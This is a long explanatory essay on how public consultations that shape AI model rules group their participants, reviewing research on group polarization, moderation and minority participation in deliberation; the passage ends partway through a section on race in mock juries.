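# Like-Minded Groups and Mixed Groups in Public Consultation on How AI Should Behave

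## How public input becomes rules for an AI model, and where grouping enters

A model specification is a document that describes how an AI model should behave, including which requests it should refuse, how it should answer political questions, and whose instructions it should follow when two parties want different things. When the document is a list of principles for use in training, people in the field often call it a constitution. Employees of AI companies write most of these documents, but in recent years some companies have also asked members of the public which rules a model should follow. Any procedure for collecting these views is called elicitation.

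The organisers of such a consultation must decide who talks to whom. They can have people who share a view or a background meet on their own, or they can mix everyone in one representative sample. This choice comes up at several stages and means different things at each.

### What the rules are for

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which apply unless someone asks for something else. The refusal to help build a bomb is a hard rule. The policy against abusive language is a default, so a user who asks for a humorous roast should generally get one. Many defaults rest on value judgements. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI wants the model to write it, and counts it as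 a violation if the model demands an ethical justification. OpenAI argues that no single answer to such questions has everyone's agreement. A more capable model would therefore not settle whether the policy is right, and the disagreement is also a fair reason to consult the public.

A written constitution shapes a model by guiding comparisons between answers. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt. A model then reads a principle, such as "choose the more respectful response", and picks the answer that fits it better. Over many prompts, these choices supply the reward for further training, which makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. People write the principles, and a model makes the comparisons that paid human raters would otherwise make. Claude models now also use the constitution to produce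 practice conversations and other training data. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long text that explains its reasons but keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It expects a model that understands the reasons to cope better with unfamiliar situations.

Neither company treats its document as a description of how its models already behave. Training can lag behind the text or miss cases, and a model can learn something the developer didn't intend.

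### The steps of a consultation

Three projects turned public input into rules for AI models in different ways. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a model on principles that ordinary Americans had proposed and voted on. In *STELA*, a Google DeepMind project, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) drew up rules from focus groups in four communities. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that led to changes in the Model Spec.

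The organisers first choose whose views will count. Huang and colleagues chose adults in the United States. Bergman and colleagues chose women, Latina/o/x people, African Americans and Southeast Asians in the same country, reasoning that the people most exposed to harm from AI systems rarely have a say in them. OpenAI looked for people worldwide and recruited about 1,000 in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Some consultations seek out particular traditions. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these dialogues might inform Claude's constitution.

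Next comes the sample. An open call for comments leaves it to readers to decide who takes part; Microsoft's request for feedback on its draft principles for model behaviour, on which Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reported, is a recent case. Citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public study a policy question and make recommendations, usually rely on a lottery with quotas. As Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, explain, organisers invite a large random set of residents, gather those who accept into a pool, and draw from that pool a panel *P* of fixed size such that for every group *g* with a quota

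$$\ell_g \le |P \cap g| \le u_g$$

The middle term is the number of panel members who belong to *g*, and the outer terms are the fewest and the most the organisers will accept. Quotas typically cover one feature at a time. A panel of 100 people with 50 women and 30 southerners can therefore satisfy both quotas even if every southerner is a man, in which case the organisers could not form a table of southern women. Quotas also depend on what the organisers can measure. Huang and colleagues balanced their 1,002 participants by age, gender, income and geography but left out race because their survey company did not track it.

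If a consultation includes discussion, the organisers have to divide the participants into groups. *A New Heuristic Algorithm for Balanced Deliberation Groups* (2024) gives five to eight as the typical size of a discussion group, so an assembly of a hundred people needs a dozen or more tables. At one weekend of the Citizens' Assembly of Scotland, the organisers mixed the tables by political view, age and gender. Bergman and colleagues instead held two separate sessions for each community, with four to six people in each session.

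Then the participants discuss or vote. The focus groups spent 90 minutes with a moderator, discussing whether particular chatbot replies were appropriate. Huang and colleagues asked people to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave, and let them add their own statements after 30 votes. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and demands that a constitution cannot meet, 275 statements remained.

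Researchers can combine participants' answers before or after rewording them as rules. Huang and colleagues combined first. They ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that multiplies the estimated shares of agreement in the different opinion groups, and kept the highest-ranked until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. They then reworded these as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Bergman and colleagues reworded first. When a participant complained that a reply sounded judgemental and mean, the researchers wrote a provisional rule against rudeness and judgement, and they later merged similar rules from different sessions. In both orders the researchers have a good deal of discretion, and a participant may not recognise the result. OpenAI acknowledges that it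 never showed its final proposals to the people whose rankings had prompted them.

Training is the last step, and not every project reaches it. Huang and colleagues trained one model on a public constitution and an otherwise identical model on a constitution written by Anthropic. Bergman and colleagues stopped after producing 38 rules. OpenAI staff reviewed the company's proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting the rest aside. OpenAI also warns that public input is less likely to change rules with higher authority in the Model Spec. A ruleset therefore does not by itself determine how a model behaves, and the composition of the groups can affect that behaviour only where the developer leaves room for public input.

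### Three meanings of "homogeneous"

Much confusion about separate groups comes from the word "homogeneous", which can refer to three kinds of group. A like-minded group consists of people who held similar opinions on the question before they met. Members of a single-community group share a background or identity but may disagree on the question. An opinion group is a cluster of people that software finds from similar voting patterns, whether or not they ever talk to one another. The term "enclave deliberation" is also ambiguous, since it covers both structured discussion among like-minded people and discussion among members of one community.

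Polis, the voting platform that Huang and colleagues adapted, records each participant's votes as a row of agreements, disagreements and passes. It reduces these rows to points on a two-dimensional map, so that people who voted alike lie close together, and a clustering algorithm then divides the points into groups. In their data, it found two groups. The researchers chose not to break the votes down by demographics, partly for privacy, so their analysis does not show whether either group was older, richer or more male than the other.

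A focus group of women who disagree about politics is a single-community group. Bergman and colleagues recruited 12 women on this basis, choosing them to vary in age, race, household income and area of residence. Whether such a group is like-minded depends on the question. The women may split over how a chatbot should discuss abortion but agree that it should not explain the wage gap as though every woman had children. Participants in the focus groups rated each chatbot reply on a seven-point scale before they met, and an organiser can use the spread of such ratings to gauge in advance how like-minded a group is on each reply. If the same women voted on Polis, the software might well put them in different opinion groups.

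A group of conservatives from every background could meet all the quotas for age, gender, income and geography that Huang and colleagues used, yet still be like-minded on questions where conservatism predicts the answer. A demographic table would show the range of backgrounds but not the shared views. This is presumably why the organisers in Scotland put political view first when they mixed their tables. On a question with no settled partisan answer, such as whether a chatbot should admit uncertainty, the same conservatives may be thoroughly mixed, and software that groups people by their votes would not necessarily keep them together. Bergman and colleagues take their notion of community from sociology, where political ties can also give people a collective identity, so for some conservatives the shared opinion and the shared identity may be hard to separate. The distinction still matters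 because discussion among people who agree may have different effects from discussion among people who merely have something in common.

### Three points at which people can be mixed

Mixing can take place in the sample, at the discussion table, or in the combining of the answers. A choice at one of these points does not fix the others. The three projects each made a different set of choices:

| Project | Sample | Discussion table | Combining the answers |
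|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Mixed: US adults | None | Agreement estimated separately in each opinion group, then multiplied |
| Bergman and colleagues | Four communities, each recruited separately | One community per table | Similar rules from all four communities merged into one list |
| OpenAI | Mixed: residents of 19 countries | None | Rankings pooled, with attention to shared preferences |

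"We used a representative sample" is an incomplete description of a consultation. An organiser could draw a representative panel and then seat it by party, which would produce like-minded tables from a mixed sample. Flanigan and Volić treat dividing participants into discussion groups as a separate mathematical problem from selecting the panel. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper on assemblies for data governance, describes organisers drawing up seating plans to spread both attitudes and demographics across the room.

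Random seating can leave many tables without a minority member, even when the panel as a whole is representative. Suppose that a minority makes up a tenth of a large panel and that organisers seat people at random at tables of seven. About 48% of the tables will have no minority member (0.9 to the seventh power), 37% will have exactly one, and around 15% will have two or more. The typical member of the majority may therefore never hear from the minority, and many minority members will have no ally at their table.

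The combining stage can also reverse an earlier choice about grouping. Three of the four communities in the focus groups held separate discussions and produced, each in its own words, a rule against making assumptions about the user. Bergman and colleagues merged the three into a single rule. Group-aware consensus does the opposite by dividing people from one sample into groups and counting each group separately. It groups them using only their votes, with no information about their backgrounds. This is convenient for privacy, but it means that a demographic minority is counted separately only if its members also vote alike.

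### Discussion and voting without discussion

Two of the three projects had no discussion tables, which limits what we can learn from them about grouping. A vote adds up people's preferences roughly as they stand. Flanigan and Volić describe deliberation as starting from the premise that citizens also need to learn, exchange reasons and revise their views. Polis falls in between, because participants see other views when they read and vote on one another's statements, but they cannot question or answer anyone. Huang and colleagues suggest that deliberation might have produced a more reflective public voice. OpenAI notes a similar weakness in its survey, where people ranked four answers to a prompt without having to weigh one principle against another.

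The focus groups did not have to agree on anything, so Bergman and colleagues decline to call their method fully deliberative. Citizens' assemblies work towards a decision, and according to *From Clicks to Consensus*, organisers often pass on only recommendations that more than 75% of members support. A minority of a fifth can be outvoted under that threshold, whereas a single remark in a focus group may be enough to start a rule.

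The difference affects what one can infer from the evidence. Group polarization is the tendency of a group's average opinion to move, after discussion, further in the direction it already leaned. It requires a discussion, so software that sorts votes already cast cannot cause it, however uniform the resulting clusters are. Experiments on like-minded groups are therefore relevant to seating plans and focus groups, but provide little evidence about the opinion groups that software produces. A voting exercise, however large, also cannot show how discussion in a mixed group affects its members' opinions. That requires measuring opinions before and after a discussion. A deliberative poll does this by surveying a representative sample before and after its members read balanced material, talk in small mixed groups and question experts.

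### How to judge the two designs

The choice between separate and mixed groups depends on three questions: whether opinions become more extreme, whether minorities are heard, and which rules result. The first can be measured by how far a group's average opinion moves during the discussion, and whether it moves in the direction the group already favoured. The second covers both whether minority members speak and persuade others in the discussion, and whether their views survive when the answers are combined. A design could do well on one of these and badly on the other. Developers care most about the third question, which is also the hardest to answer from existing projects. The public constitution and the focus-group ruleset came from different populations, who responded to different material by different methods, so differences between the two documents cannot be attributed to grouping alone.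 A clean test would keep the population, the material and the method of combining answers constant, and vary only how people were grouped.

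## Do like-minded groups become more extreme?

The usual objection to seating people with others who agree with them is that they will talk one another into stronger views. This is group polarization, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, distinguishes both from conformity within a group and from disagreement between groups. Suppose that the members of a group rate a proposed rule for a chatbot from 0 to 10, with 5 as the neutral point. If $\bar{x}$ is their average rating before the discussion and $\bar{y}$ their average afterwards, the group has polarized when

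$$(\bar{y}-\bar{x})(\bar{x}-5) > 0$$

The first bracket is the group's shift and the second is its initial lean, so the product is positive only if the group moved further in the direction it already leaned.

Conformity is different from polarization. If four members start at 6, 7, 7 and 8 and all settle on 7, they have conformed, but the group has not polarized because its average is still 7. If they finish at 7, 8, 8 and 9, the group has polarized, even though its members disagree with one another as much as before. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) call convergence on a single attitude "homogenization," which distinguishes it from polarization.

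Polarization is also different from growing disagreement between groups, although it can cause such disagreement. If one group moves from 7 to 8 while another moves from 3 to 2, the gap between them widens from 4 points to 6. But a group can also polarize while the gap narrows, if the other group moves towards it faster.

"Extreme" here means further in the direction the group already leaned, and has no political meaning. For a master's thesis at MIT, J. A. F. Stoner asked management students to advise people facing a risk, such as whether to leave a secure job for a new company that might fail. The students answered alone, then agreed on an answer as a group, then answered alone again. Twelve of the thirteen groups chose more risk than their median member had. In the final private answers, 39% of the students had moved towards risk, 16% had moved towards caution and the rest had not moved.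 This first seemed to show that groups generally prefer more risk, but other researchers then found questions on which groups reliably became more cautious, such as whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain. Groups moved in the direction of their initial lean, and they moved further when the lean was stronger.

Stoner measured both the group's decision and its members' private opinions afterwards. These are easy to confuse, but they can shift differently. A consultation on chatbot rules may use either one, depending on whether the organisers ask each table for an agreed recommendation or survey the participants individually.

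### Two mechanisms

Most explanations of polarization start from the arguments that a group's members know. For example, four people might be discussing whether a chatbot should refuse to state medicine doses. Each person's position is the number of arguments they know for refusal minus the number they know against it. All four know the same single argument against refusal, and each knows two arguments for it: the first person knows A and B, the second B and C, the third C and D, and the fourth D and A. Everyone therefore starts at 2 − 1 = +1. Once they have shared all their arguments, everyone knows A, B, C and D and the one argument against, so everyone finishes at 4 − 1 = +3. The group has polarized without anyone giving in to pressure, because each member learned two new arguments, both for refusal.

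Now suppose that two of the four lean the other way, and that the group as a whole knows three arguments on each side. Once they have shared all six, everyone ends at 0. A briefing could also have stopped the shift in the like-minded group. If the organisers had supplied two arguments against refusal that none of the four had thought of, the final balance would have been 4 − 3 = +1, where they started. The example is crude, since real arguments differ in weight and Sunstein notes that confident speakers persuade more. But it helps explain why discussion moves people less on questions they have heard debated for years, since they already know most of the arguments.

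The other mechanism is social comparison. Many people like to think they are a little ahead of those around them in a quality they value, such as boldness or commitment to equality. Before a discussion they can only guess where the others stand, and they tend to assume they are already ahead. When they hear the others and find that they are only average, they move further in that direction to get ahead again. If several members do this, the group's average moves too. This differs from conformity, which would pull members toward the middle of the group.

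Sunstein reports that learning other people's positions without discussion produced a shift about half as large as discussion did. This is consistent with social comparison as the explanation but not conclusive, because people may also treat others' opinions as evidence about the right answer.

Both mechanisms are stronger when members feel they belong together. In one experiment Sunstein describes, some students worked at computers in separate rooms and others shared an office. The researchers also told some of the students that their group consisted only of first-year psychology students and that the test was of the group, not of individuals. Polarization was greatest among students who sat alone and had been told this, and smallest among those who sat alone and had not. An online discussion whose members know about each other only what they have in common resembles the condition with the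 most polarization.

### Sunstein's case against enclaves, and the Colorado experiment

Sunstein's argument against enclave deliberation can be set out as follows:

1. When people who lean the same way discuss a question, they usually end up further in that direction.
2. They move because they hear mostly one side's arguments, and because they care how they compare with the others in the room.
3. These causes would push the group the same way whether its initial lean was right or wrong.
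4. The stronger position that emerges therefore deserves little more trust than the members' initial opinions, and possibly less.
5. Mixed company supplies the missing arguments and so weakens the effect.

Conclusion: organisers should make sure that people who deliberate meet a range of reasonable competing views.

Sunstein thinks it is rational to change one's mind after hearing new arguments, or to care about one's reputation. But rational people can still reason their way to a mistake if the arguments they hear mostly favor one side.

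Sunstein acknowledges a difficulty with the word "reasonable" in the conclusion. Somebody has to decide which views to include, and if the organisers already know enough to decide that, it is unclear why they need a discussion. Sunstein answers that people can often tell which views are reasonable without knowing which one is right. That seems correct, but in a consultation on AI rules the person making this judgement may work for the company whose model is under discussion, so the judgement should at least be public.

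In *Excerpt from Going to Extremes*, Sunstein (2014) also sees a use for enclaves of like-minded people, because some cultural minorities have too little influence in mixed groups. But he adds that no one can say in the abstract that enclaves will move in a desirable direction.

Sunstein helped to test the first premise. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Liberals and conservatives each moved further toward their own side on all three issues. Opinions within the groups also grew more alike, and the two cities ended further apart. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports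 that even the opinions people gave anonymously became more extreme, so the shift was not just a show of loyalty in front of the others.

This is good evidence that the effect occurs outside the psychology laboratory and on real political questions. It is weaker evidence about whether to seat like-minded people together at a consultation. Every group was like-minded, so the experiment cannot show what the same people would have done in a mixed group. The members of each group also lived in the same city, so each was close to being a single-community group too. And they talked without a briefing, a moderator or any rules of discussion, which few organisers of a public consultation would allow.

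### Like-minded groups that did not polarize

Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, kept the usual features of a citizens' forum and varied only how people were grouped. They mailed a survey on immigration to 12,000 adults in the Turku region of Finland and used 14 questions to place each respondent on a scale from 0 to 14, where higher numbers mean friendlier attitudes to immigration. They excluded people near the middle and invited people from both sides to a day of discussion, which 207 attended.

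A lottery then assigned participants to like-minded or mixed groups. Five groups had only opponents of immigration, ten had only supporters, and eleven had four people from each side. Everyone heard the same briefing on basic facts. A trained moderator read out rules about showing respect, giving reasons and being open to other views, and the groups then talked for about four hours, including lunch. A control group filled in the surveys but did not attend.

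The average changes, in points on the 14-point scale, were:

| Initial view | Like-minded groups | Mixed groups | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against immigration | +0.67 | +1.8 | +0.49 |
| For immigration | Slightly up | No change | −0.51 |

The opponents who talked only to other opponents became more tolerant, the opposite of what Sunstein's first premise implies. Supporters in like-minded groups did polarize, but only slightly. The opponents moved further in the same direction, so the gap between the two kinds of like-minded group narrowed. People learned roughly the same amount in either kind of group. The average share of correct answers to questions about immigration rose from 43% to 63%, mostly on points the briefing had covered.

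However, the last column of the table shows that opponents in the control group also became more tolerant, by 0.49 points, without discussing anything. Part of the reason may be regression to the mean, since people selected for giving unusually strong answers tend to give milder ones the next time. Subtracting the control group's change leaves a shift of only about 0.18 points among opponents in like-minded groups, compared with about 1.3 in mixed ones. Supporters in the control group moved towards the middle, while those in like-minded groups became slightly more extreme, so like-minded discussion probably polarized supporters more than the uncorrected figures suggest.

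The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that like-minded discussion did not make opponents more hostile, but it does not show that discussion made them tolerant. In a follow-up survey three weeks later, they had moved further, to 1.1 points above their starting position. This suggests they were not only being polite on the day, though the control group did not take the follow-up survey. Attendance may also have made the result look more favourable, because the opponents who stayed away held harsher views than those who came.

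*Deliberation in Group Decisions* (Jachimowicz and Puppe, 2025) reports an experiment with 216 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe. Each received 10 points, worth 50 cents apiece, and decided how many to keep and how many to give to a local refugee organisation. The participants then joined groups of three, discussed the same choice in an anonymous chat and voted on how much to keep. Finally, each participant decided alone again. In some sessions, the median vote decided the group's outcome. In others, the vote had to be unanimous, and no allocation was made if the group failed to agree.

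In groups where everyone had started out selfish, the average amount kept fell from 9.04 points to 7.19 in the group vote, then rose to 8.58 when people decided alone again. In like-minded generous groups, the average went from 2.94 to 3.42 and back to 2.86, though these changes were not statistically significant. In mixed groups, it went from 6.16 to 5.51 and back to 6.08. Group votes moved towards an even split in both like-minded and mixed groups, and the movement disappeared almost completely when people decided alone again.

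Group composition still made some difference. Selfish people in mixed groups came down to 6.52 on average, further than those in all-selfish groups. The all-selfish groups also had little room to become more extreme, because they started at 9.04 out of 10 and could rise by less than one point but fall by nine.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the figures. Jachimowicz and Puppe changed their dividing line between selfish and generous from five points to six after seeing the first decisions, so a person who split the money equally counts as generous. Their tests also treat the 48 members of selfish groups as separate observations, although there were only 16 such groups and members of a group usually voted alike. The fall from 9.04 to 7.19 is probably too large for either problem to explain. Regression to the mean is also unlikely to account for most of the fall, because the figure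 later returned to 8.58.

### Why the results conflict

The Finnish forum had a moderator and rules and the Colorado groups did not, which is the obvious explanation for their different results. *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) tested this explanation directly. The researchers recruited 187 Finnish speakers with clear views for or against the status of Swedish in Finland, put them all in like-minded groups, and gave them the same neutral information. A moderator enforced rules of discussion in half the groups, chosen at random, and only watched in the others.

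On average, opinions became more extreme by 0.31 points on a 14-point scale without active moderation and less extreme by 0.16 points with it. Opponents of Swedish became 0.25 points more negative without active moderation and 0.32 points more positive with it. Supporters became 0.37 points more positive without active moderation and hardly changed with it.

This is the most useful result for anyone planning a consultation, because it separates the effect of moderation from the effect of information. All the groups had the balanced briefing, and the unmoderated ones still polarized. A fair information pack is apparently not enough to prevent polarization if nobody asks the group to consider what is in it. However, the effect is small, at roughly half a point out of 14, and the experiment cannot show whether the rules or the moderator caused it, since the groups got both or neither.

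Information may still matter. Sunstein accepts that groups in deliberative polls do not systematically polarize, and he credits the balanced material. In the Finnish immigration experiment, among supporters in like-minded groups, only those who had learned little during the day polarized. The argument-stock mechanism would predict this, but participants were not assigned to learn, and people who learn easily may differ from others in many ways.

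Moderation cannot be the whole explanation either. The groups in Karlsruhe had no moderator or briefing and chatted for only about five minutes on average, yet they did not polarize. The topic seems to matter more here. An even split is a familiar standard of fairness, and appeals to fairness were the most common argument in the chats. Some selfish participants kept quiet about their first decision. Jachimowicz and Puppe conclude that people voted for what seemed socially appropriate. The return to selfish choices afterwards supports this conclusion, because some of the effect should have lasted if the arguments had persuaded anyone.

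Something similar may have happened with immigration. Relative to the control group, every category of participant moved towards tolerance, whoever they talked with. In a study of 300 mock juries, Sunstein and his co-authors found that ratings of how severely to punish a company polarized in the usual way, with lenient juries becoming more lenient and harsh juries harsher. But once a jury's members favoured awarding any money at all, discussion usually raised the amount. Sunstein calls this rhetorical asymmetry, because it was easier to argue for a larger sum, on the grounds that the company needed a clear signal, than for a smaller one. In Finland, tolerance may have been easier to argue for aloud than exclusion, even among people who favoured exclusion. Neither side of the dispute over Swedish apparently had such an advantage, and there the unmoderated groups moved apart.

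In Karlsruhe, the decision rule made no significant difference across all groups, and 29 of the 37 groups under the median rule voted unanimously without having to. Sunstein suggested that requiring unanimity could drag a group to an extreme, because members with extreme views are often the most stubborn. But like-minded selfish groups kept less on average when they needed unanimity (6.8 points) than under the median rule (7.6). Whether a group must produce a joint decision at all probably matters more. The fairness norm influenced people when they had to agree on a number in front of others, and it lost most of its influence once they were alone.

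The evidence thus supports Sunstein's first premise for discussions that are less structured than most public consultations. People who lean the same way will probably become more extreme if they talk without guidance about a question on which neither side is clearly more respectable. A moderator who enforces rules can prevent this, and a strong social norm can override it.

### When a shift is a mistake

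A like-minded group that polarizes may have moved closer to the truth. Sunstein himself points out that polarization probably fuelled the movement against slavery, and that the same mechanisms can make a group of moderates more firmly moderate. Grönlund, Herne and Strandberg also argue that polarization is not always a dysfunction of deliberation.

The four people discussing medicine doses each moved from +1 to +3 after hearing two arguments they had not known. If the arguments were good, each member was right to move on the evidence available. But a member who knew how the group had been chosen should have moved less. Nobody in the room was likely to know the arguments against refusal, so she could not infer from their absence that few existed. Her shift was justified if she would stay at +3 after hearing those arguments, but if she would fall back to +1, it was a result of how the group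 was chosen.

This suggests that organisers could test a like-minded group after it has reached its position by giving its members the best opposing arguments and asking them again. They can also check whether members' factual knowledge improved, since mistakes on factual questions are easy to recognise. The results are not always encouraging. In an experiment Sunstein describes, groups of three had to choose among three candidates for a marketing job, with each member holding only part of the information. Almost none chose the candidate who was plainly the best match. Members shared the good points of the emerging favourite and kept back the bad ones, and groups that met online did this about twice as much as those that met in person.

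A group that becomes more moderate deserves the same scrutiny. The selfish groups in Karlsruhe ended up closer to an even split, which many people would call an improvement, but the members' private choices show that few had changed their minds. If participants agreed on a mild rule for chatbots in the same way, the rule would reflect what they were willing to defend in front of others. That might be a good basis for a public rule, but it would be misleading to present it as their considered opinion.

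The third premise of Sunstein's argument therefore holds in a weaker form. One-sided discussion pushes people the same way whether they are right or wrong, so the shift alone is poor evidence of whether they are right.

### From immigration to chatbot rules

None of these experiments concerned AI. Immigration and the status of Swedish are long-running disputes in Finland, and most adults there have heard the arguments many times. Few people have spent years arguing about whether a chatbot should volunteer a moral objection to a legal request. According to Sunstein, people's views shift least when they have thought a great deal about them, and groups generally polarize when their members lean one way without holding the view firmly. People's views on many questions about chatbots fit this second description fairly well.

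Mixed groups should also have more effect on such questions. In an experiment that Sunstein cites, researchers put three people from one side together with three from the other. The two sides converged most on obscure facts, such as the population of the United States in 1900, and least on well-known controversies such as capital punishment. These findings suggest that the way people are grouped matters more when they discuss chatbot rules than when they discuss immigration. This is an inference from other topics, however, and people will bring old loyalties to some questions about chatbots. A group that agrees about abortion, for example, already shares views that bear on how a model should talk about it.

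Weak opinions also make the wording of the question more important. Sunstein gives the example of people who favour better job opportunities for women but are wary of "feminism". Discussing job opportunities could lead one group to support them strongly, while discussing feminism could lead an otherwise identical group to reject it strongly. Similarly, a group might lean towards both protecting vulnerable users and treating adults as adults. It may end up favouring strict rules if the organisers ask about protection, or lax ones if they ask about autonomy. Putting each version of the question to a different group would at least reveal the problem.

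They also create a measurement problem. Someone without a settled view may rate a chatbot's answer 7 today and 5 next week. If organisers form like-minded groups from a single rating, they will select many people who happened to score high that day, and those people will drift back towards the middle whatever they discuss, which could hide real polarization. The problem appeared in the Finnish control group even on immigration, where the researchers averaged over 14 questions and opinions were presumably more stable. A consultation on chatbot rules would need a control group too, or at least two ratings before the discussion.

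The Finnish immigration groups were also protected because their members were strangers and the researchers never told them that they had been sorted by opinion. In some consultations, such as a focus group for a single community, participants usually know what they have in common because the organisers invited them for that reason. They may disagree about the rules, and so have less of a shared opinion to strengthen. But if they lean the same way, their sense of belonging together will tend to make them lean further.

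## Are minorities heard better among themselves?

A sense of belonging can push a group further in the direction it already leans, but it is also why some theorists want separate groups. They argue that people with low standing in society speak more freely, and find out what they want to say, when nobody of higher standing is present. In this debate, a "minority" is any group that tends to carry less weight in discussion. This can include women, who are about half the population but are often outnumbered in discussions.

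### The argument for protected spaces

The philosopher Nancy Fraser criticised the idea that people can debate as equals by agreeing to ignore differences in status. Fraser argued that these differences still affect who interrupts whom, whose remarks get a reply and which way of speaking sounds reasonable. Fraser concluded that subordinate groups need their own settings, which Fraser called "subaltern counterpublics", to work out their interests before pressing them in public. Fraser's main example was American feminism, whose journals, bookstores and meetings produced terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape". The political scientist Jane Mansbridge writes in *The Long Life of Nancy Fraser's "Rethinking the Public Sphere"* that theorists of deliberation have since adopted both the concern with inequality and the idea of several competing publics.

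Mansbridge had also called for "enclaves of protected discourse and action", and Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2017) think the term "enclave deliberation" probably originated there, as they write in *Empathy in a Citizen Deliberation Experiment*. Lynn Sanders, another political scientist, made the complaint measurable by arguing that participation is not equal if some kinds of people routinely speak more than others. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) quote this remark and test it in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*. The philosopher Iris Marion Young added that people in different social positions notice different things and express them differently. Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg (2025) apply this idea to race in *Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups*.

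Combined, these ideas give the following argument:

1. In mixed company, people of higher status speak more, and others give their words more weight.
2. People can put some needs into words only after talking with others who share them.
3. A mixed group will therefore miss some of what its lower-status members need, even when they are present.

Conclusion: a consultation should let these people talk among themselves at some stage.

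Experiments can measure who speaks and who has influence. It is harder to show that a need went unspoken, because that requires knowing what the same people would have said in a different group. The conclusion that minorities are heard better among themselves also depends on the unstated assumption that whoever writes the rules will pay attention to what a separate group reports.

### How often a minority is at the table

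Random seating leaves many tables without a minority member, and the smaller the minority, the more tables it misses. If a minority makes up a share $p$ of the population and organisers seat a large random panel at tables of $n$ people, the chances that a given table has no minority member, and that it has at most one, are

$$P(0) = (1-p)^n \qquad P(0 \text{ or } 1) = (1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

For tables of ten, this gives:

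| Minority's share of the population | Table has no member | Table has at most one | A member who is there is alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 91% | 63% |
| 10% | 35% | 74% | 39% |
| 20% | 11% | 38% | 13% |

The last column shows the chance that a minority member at a table of ten is the only member of that minority there. Larger tables are not a practical remedy, because a table would need 45 people, too many for one conversation, to have a 90% chance of including at least one member of a 5% minority.

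The make-up of real groups is close to what the formula predicts. Elder and colleagues analysed 407 six-person mock juries in Phoenix, Arizona, drawn from a pool that was 14% people of colour. The formula predicts that 80% of such juries would have at most one person of colour, and 81% did.

These figures describe single tables. A random panel of 100 has only a 0.6% chance of including no one from a 5% minority. The minority's view can therefore enter the consultation somewhere, but most tables will reach their conclusions without it. This matters most when each table passes on only what most of its members support.

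In a passage that Karpowitz and colleagues quote, Mansbridge says that a single representative can in theory supply a missing perspective, but that disadvantaged groups often need more people in the room in practice. This is partly to build a critical mass and partly because their members disagree among themselves.

Organisers can choose who sits together, but this does not change the number of minority members on the panel. If a panel of 100 has ten minority members and ten tables, organisers could put one at each table, so that everyone hears from the minority but each member is alone. They could put two at each of five tables, which gives every minority member an ally but leaves the other five tables without any. Or they could put all ten at one table, which makes it a single-community group. Recruiting more minority members would ease the problem, but putting three at every table would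 require 30 of them, and the panel would no longer match the population.

### Who speaks and who has influence

Karpowitz and colleagues tested whether being the only woman at a table changes what happens there, using 470 people in 94 groups of five. The participants knew that they would later earn money on a task, and each group had to choose the most just way of sharing the earnings. They could let everyone keep their own, guarantee a minimum, or split everything equally. The researchers randomly varied the number of women in the group, from none to five, and whether the group decided by majority or unanimously. They recorded each person on a separate audio track to measure how long everyone spoke. An equal share of the speaking time would be 20% per person.

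| Women in the group | Majority rule: average man | Majority rule: average woman | Unanimity: average man | Unanimity: average woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke about 60% as much as the average man in her group. Afterwards, each participant privately named the group's most influential member, and no lone woman in a majority-rule group came first. People who spoke more got more of these votes. Differences in speaking time accounted for about 59% of the effect that the number of women and the decision rule had on the gender gap in influence.

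A unanimity rule brought a lone woman close to an equal share of the speaking time, presumably because the group could not finish without her vote. A lone man got a similar boost, speaking for 29% of the time among four women. Being more numerous helped women only under majority rule, and only once they held four of the five seats. The remaining gap in groups with three women may be due to chance, as the researchers suggest, since there were only seven such groups.

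*Gender Inequality in Deliberation* (Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, 2014) looked at how people responded to one another. Under majority rule with few women present, interruptions of women were more often hostile than supportive, and both the women themselves and others then saw them as less influential. Under unanimity rule or with many women present, the interruptions were more often supportive.

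If small minorities also need four seats in five, mixed designs will have difficulty providing them. Ten minority members on a panel of 100 could fill four of the five seats at only two tables, and those tables would be almost single-community groups. Changing the decision rule would be much easier.

For race, however, unanimity does not seem to be enough. The Phoenix juries had to agree unanimously on how heavily to punish a company that had harmed someone. Before the discussion, the people of colour privately favoured penalties about $2 million higher on average than white jurors did. Elder and colleagues matched the recordings to these private preferences to see whether people said what they thought and whether others took it up. White jurors spoke longer, were more likely to speak at the important moments near the beginning and end, and mentioned their own preferred penalty more often.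 The gap remained among people with similar preferences, education and income, and having a second person of colour on the jury did not reduce it.

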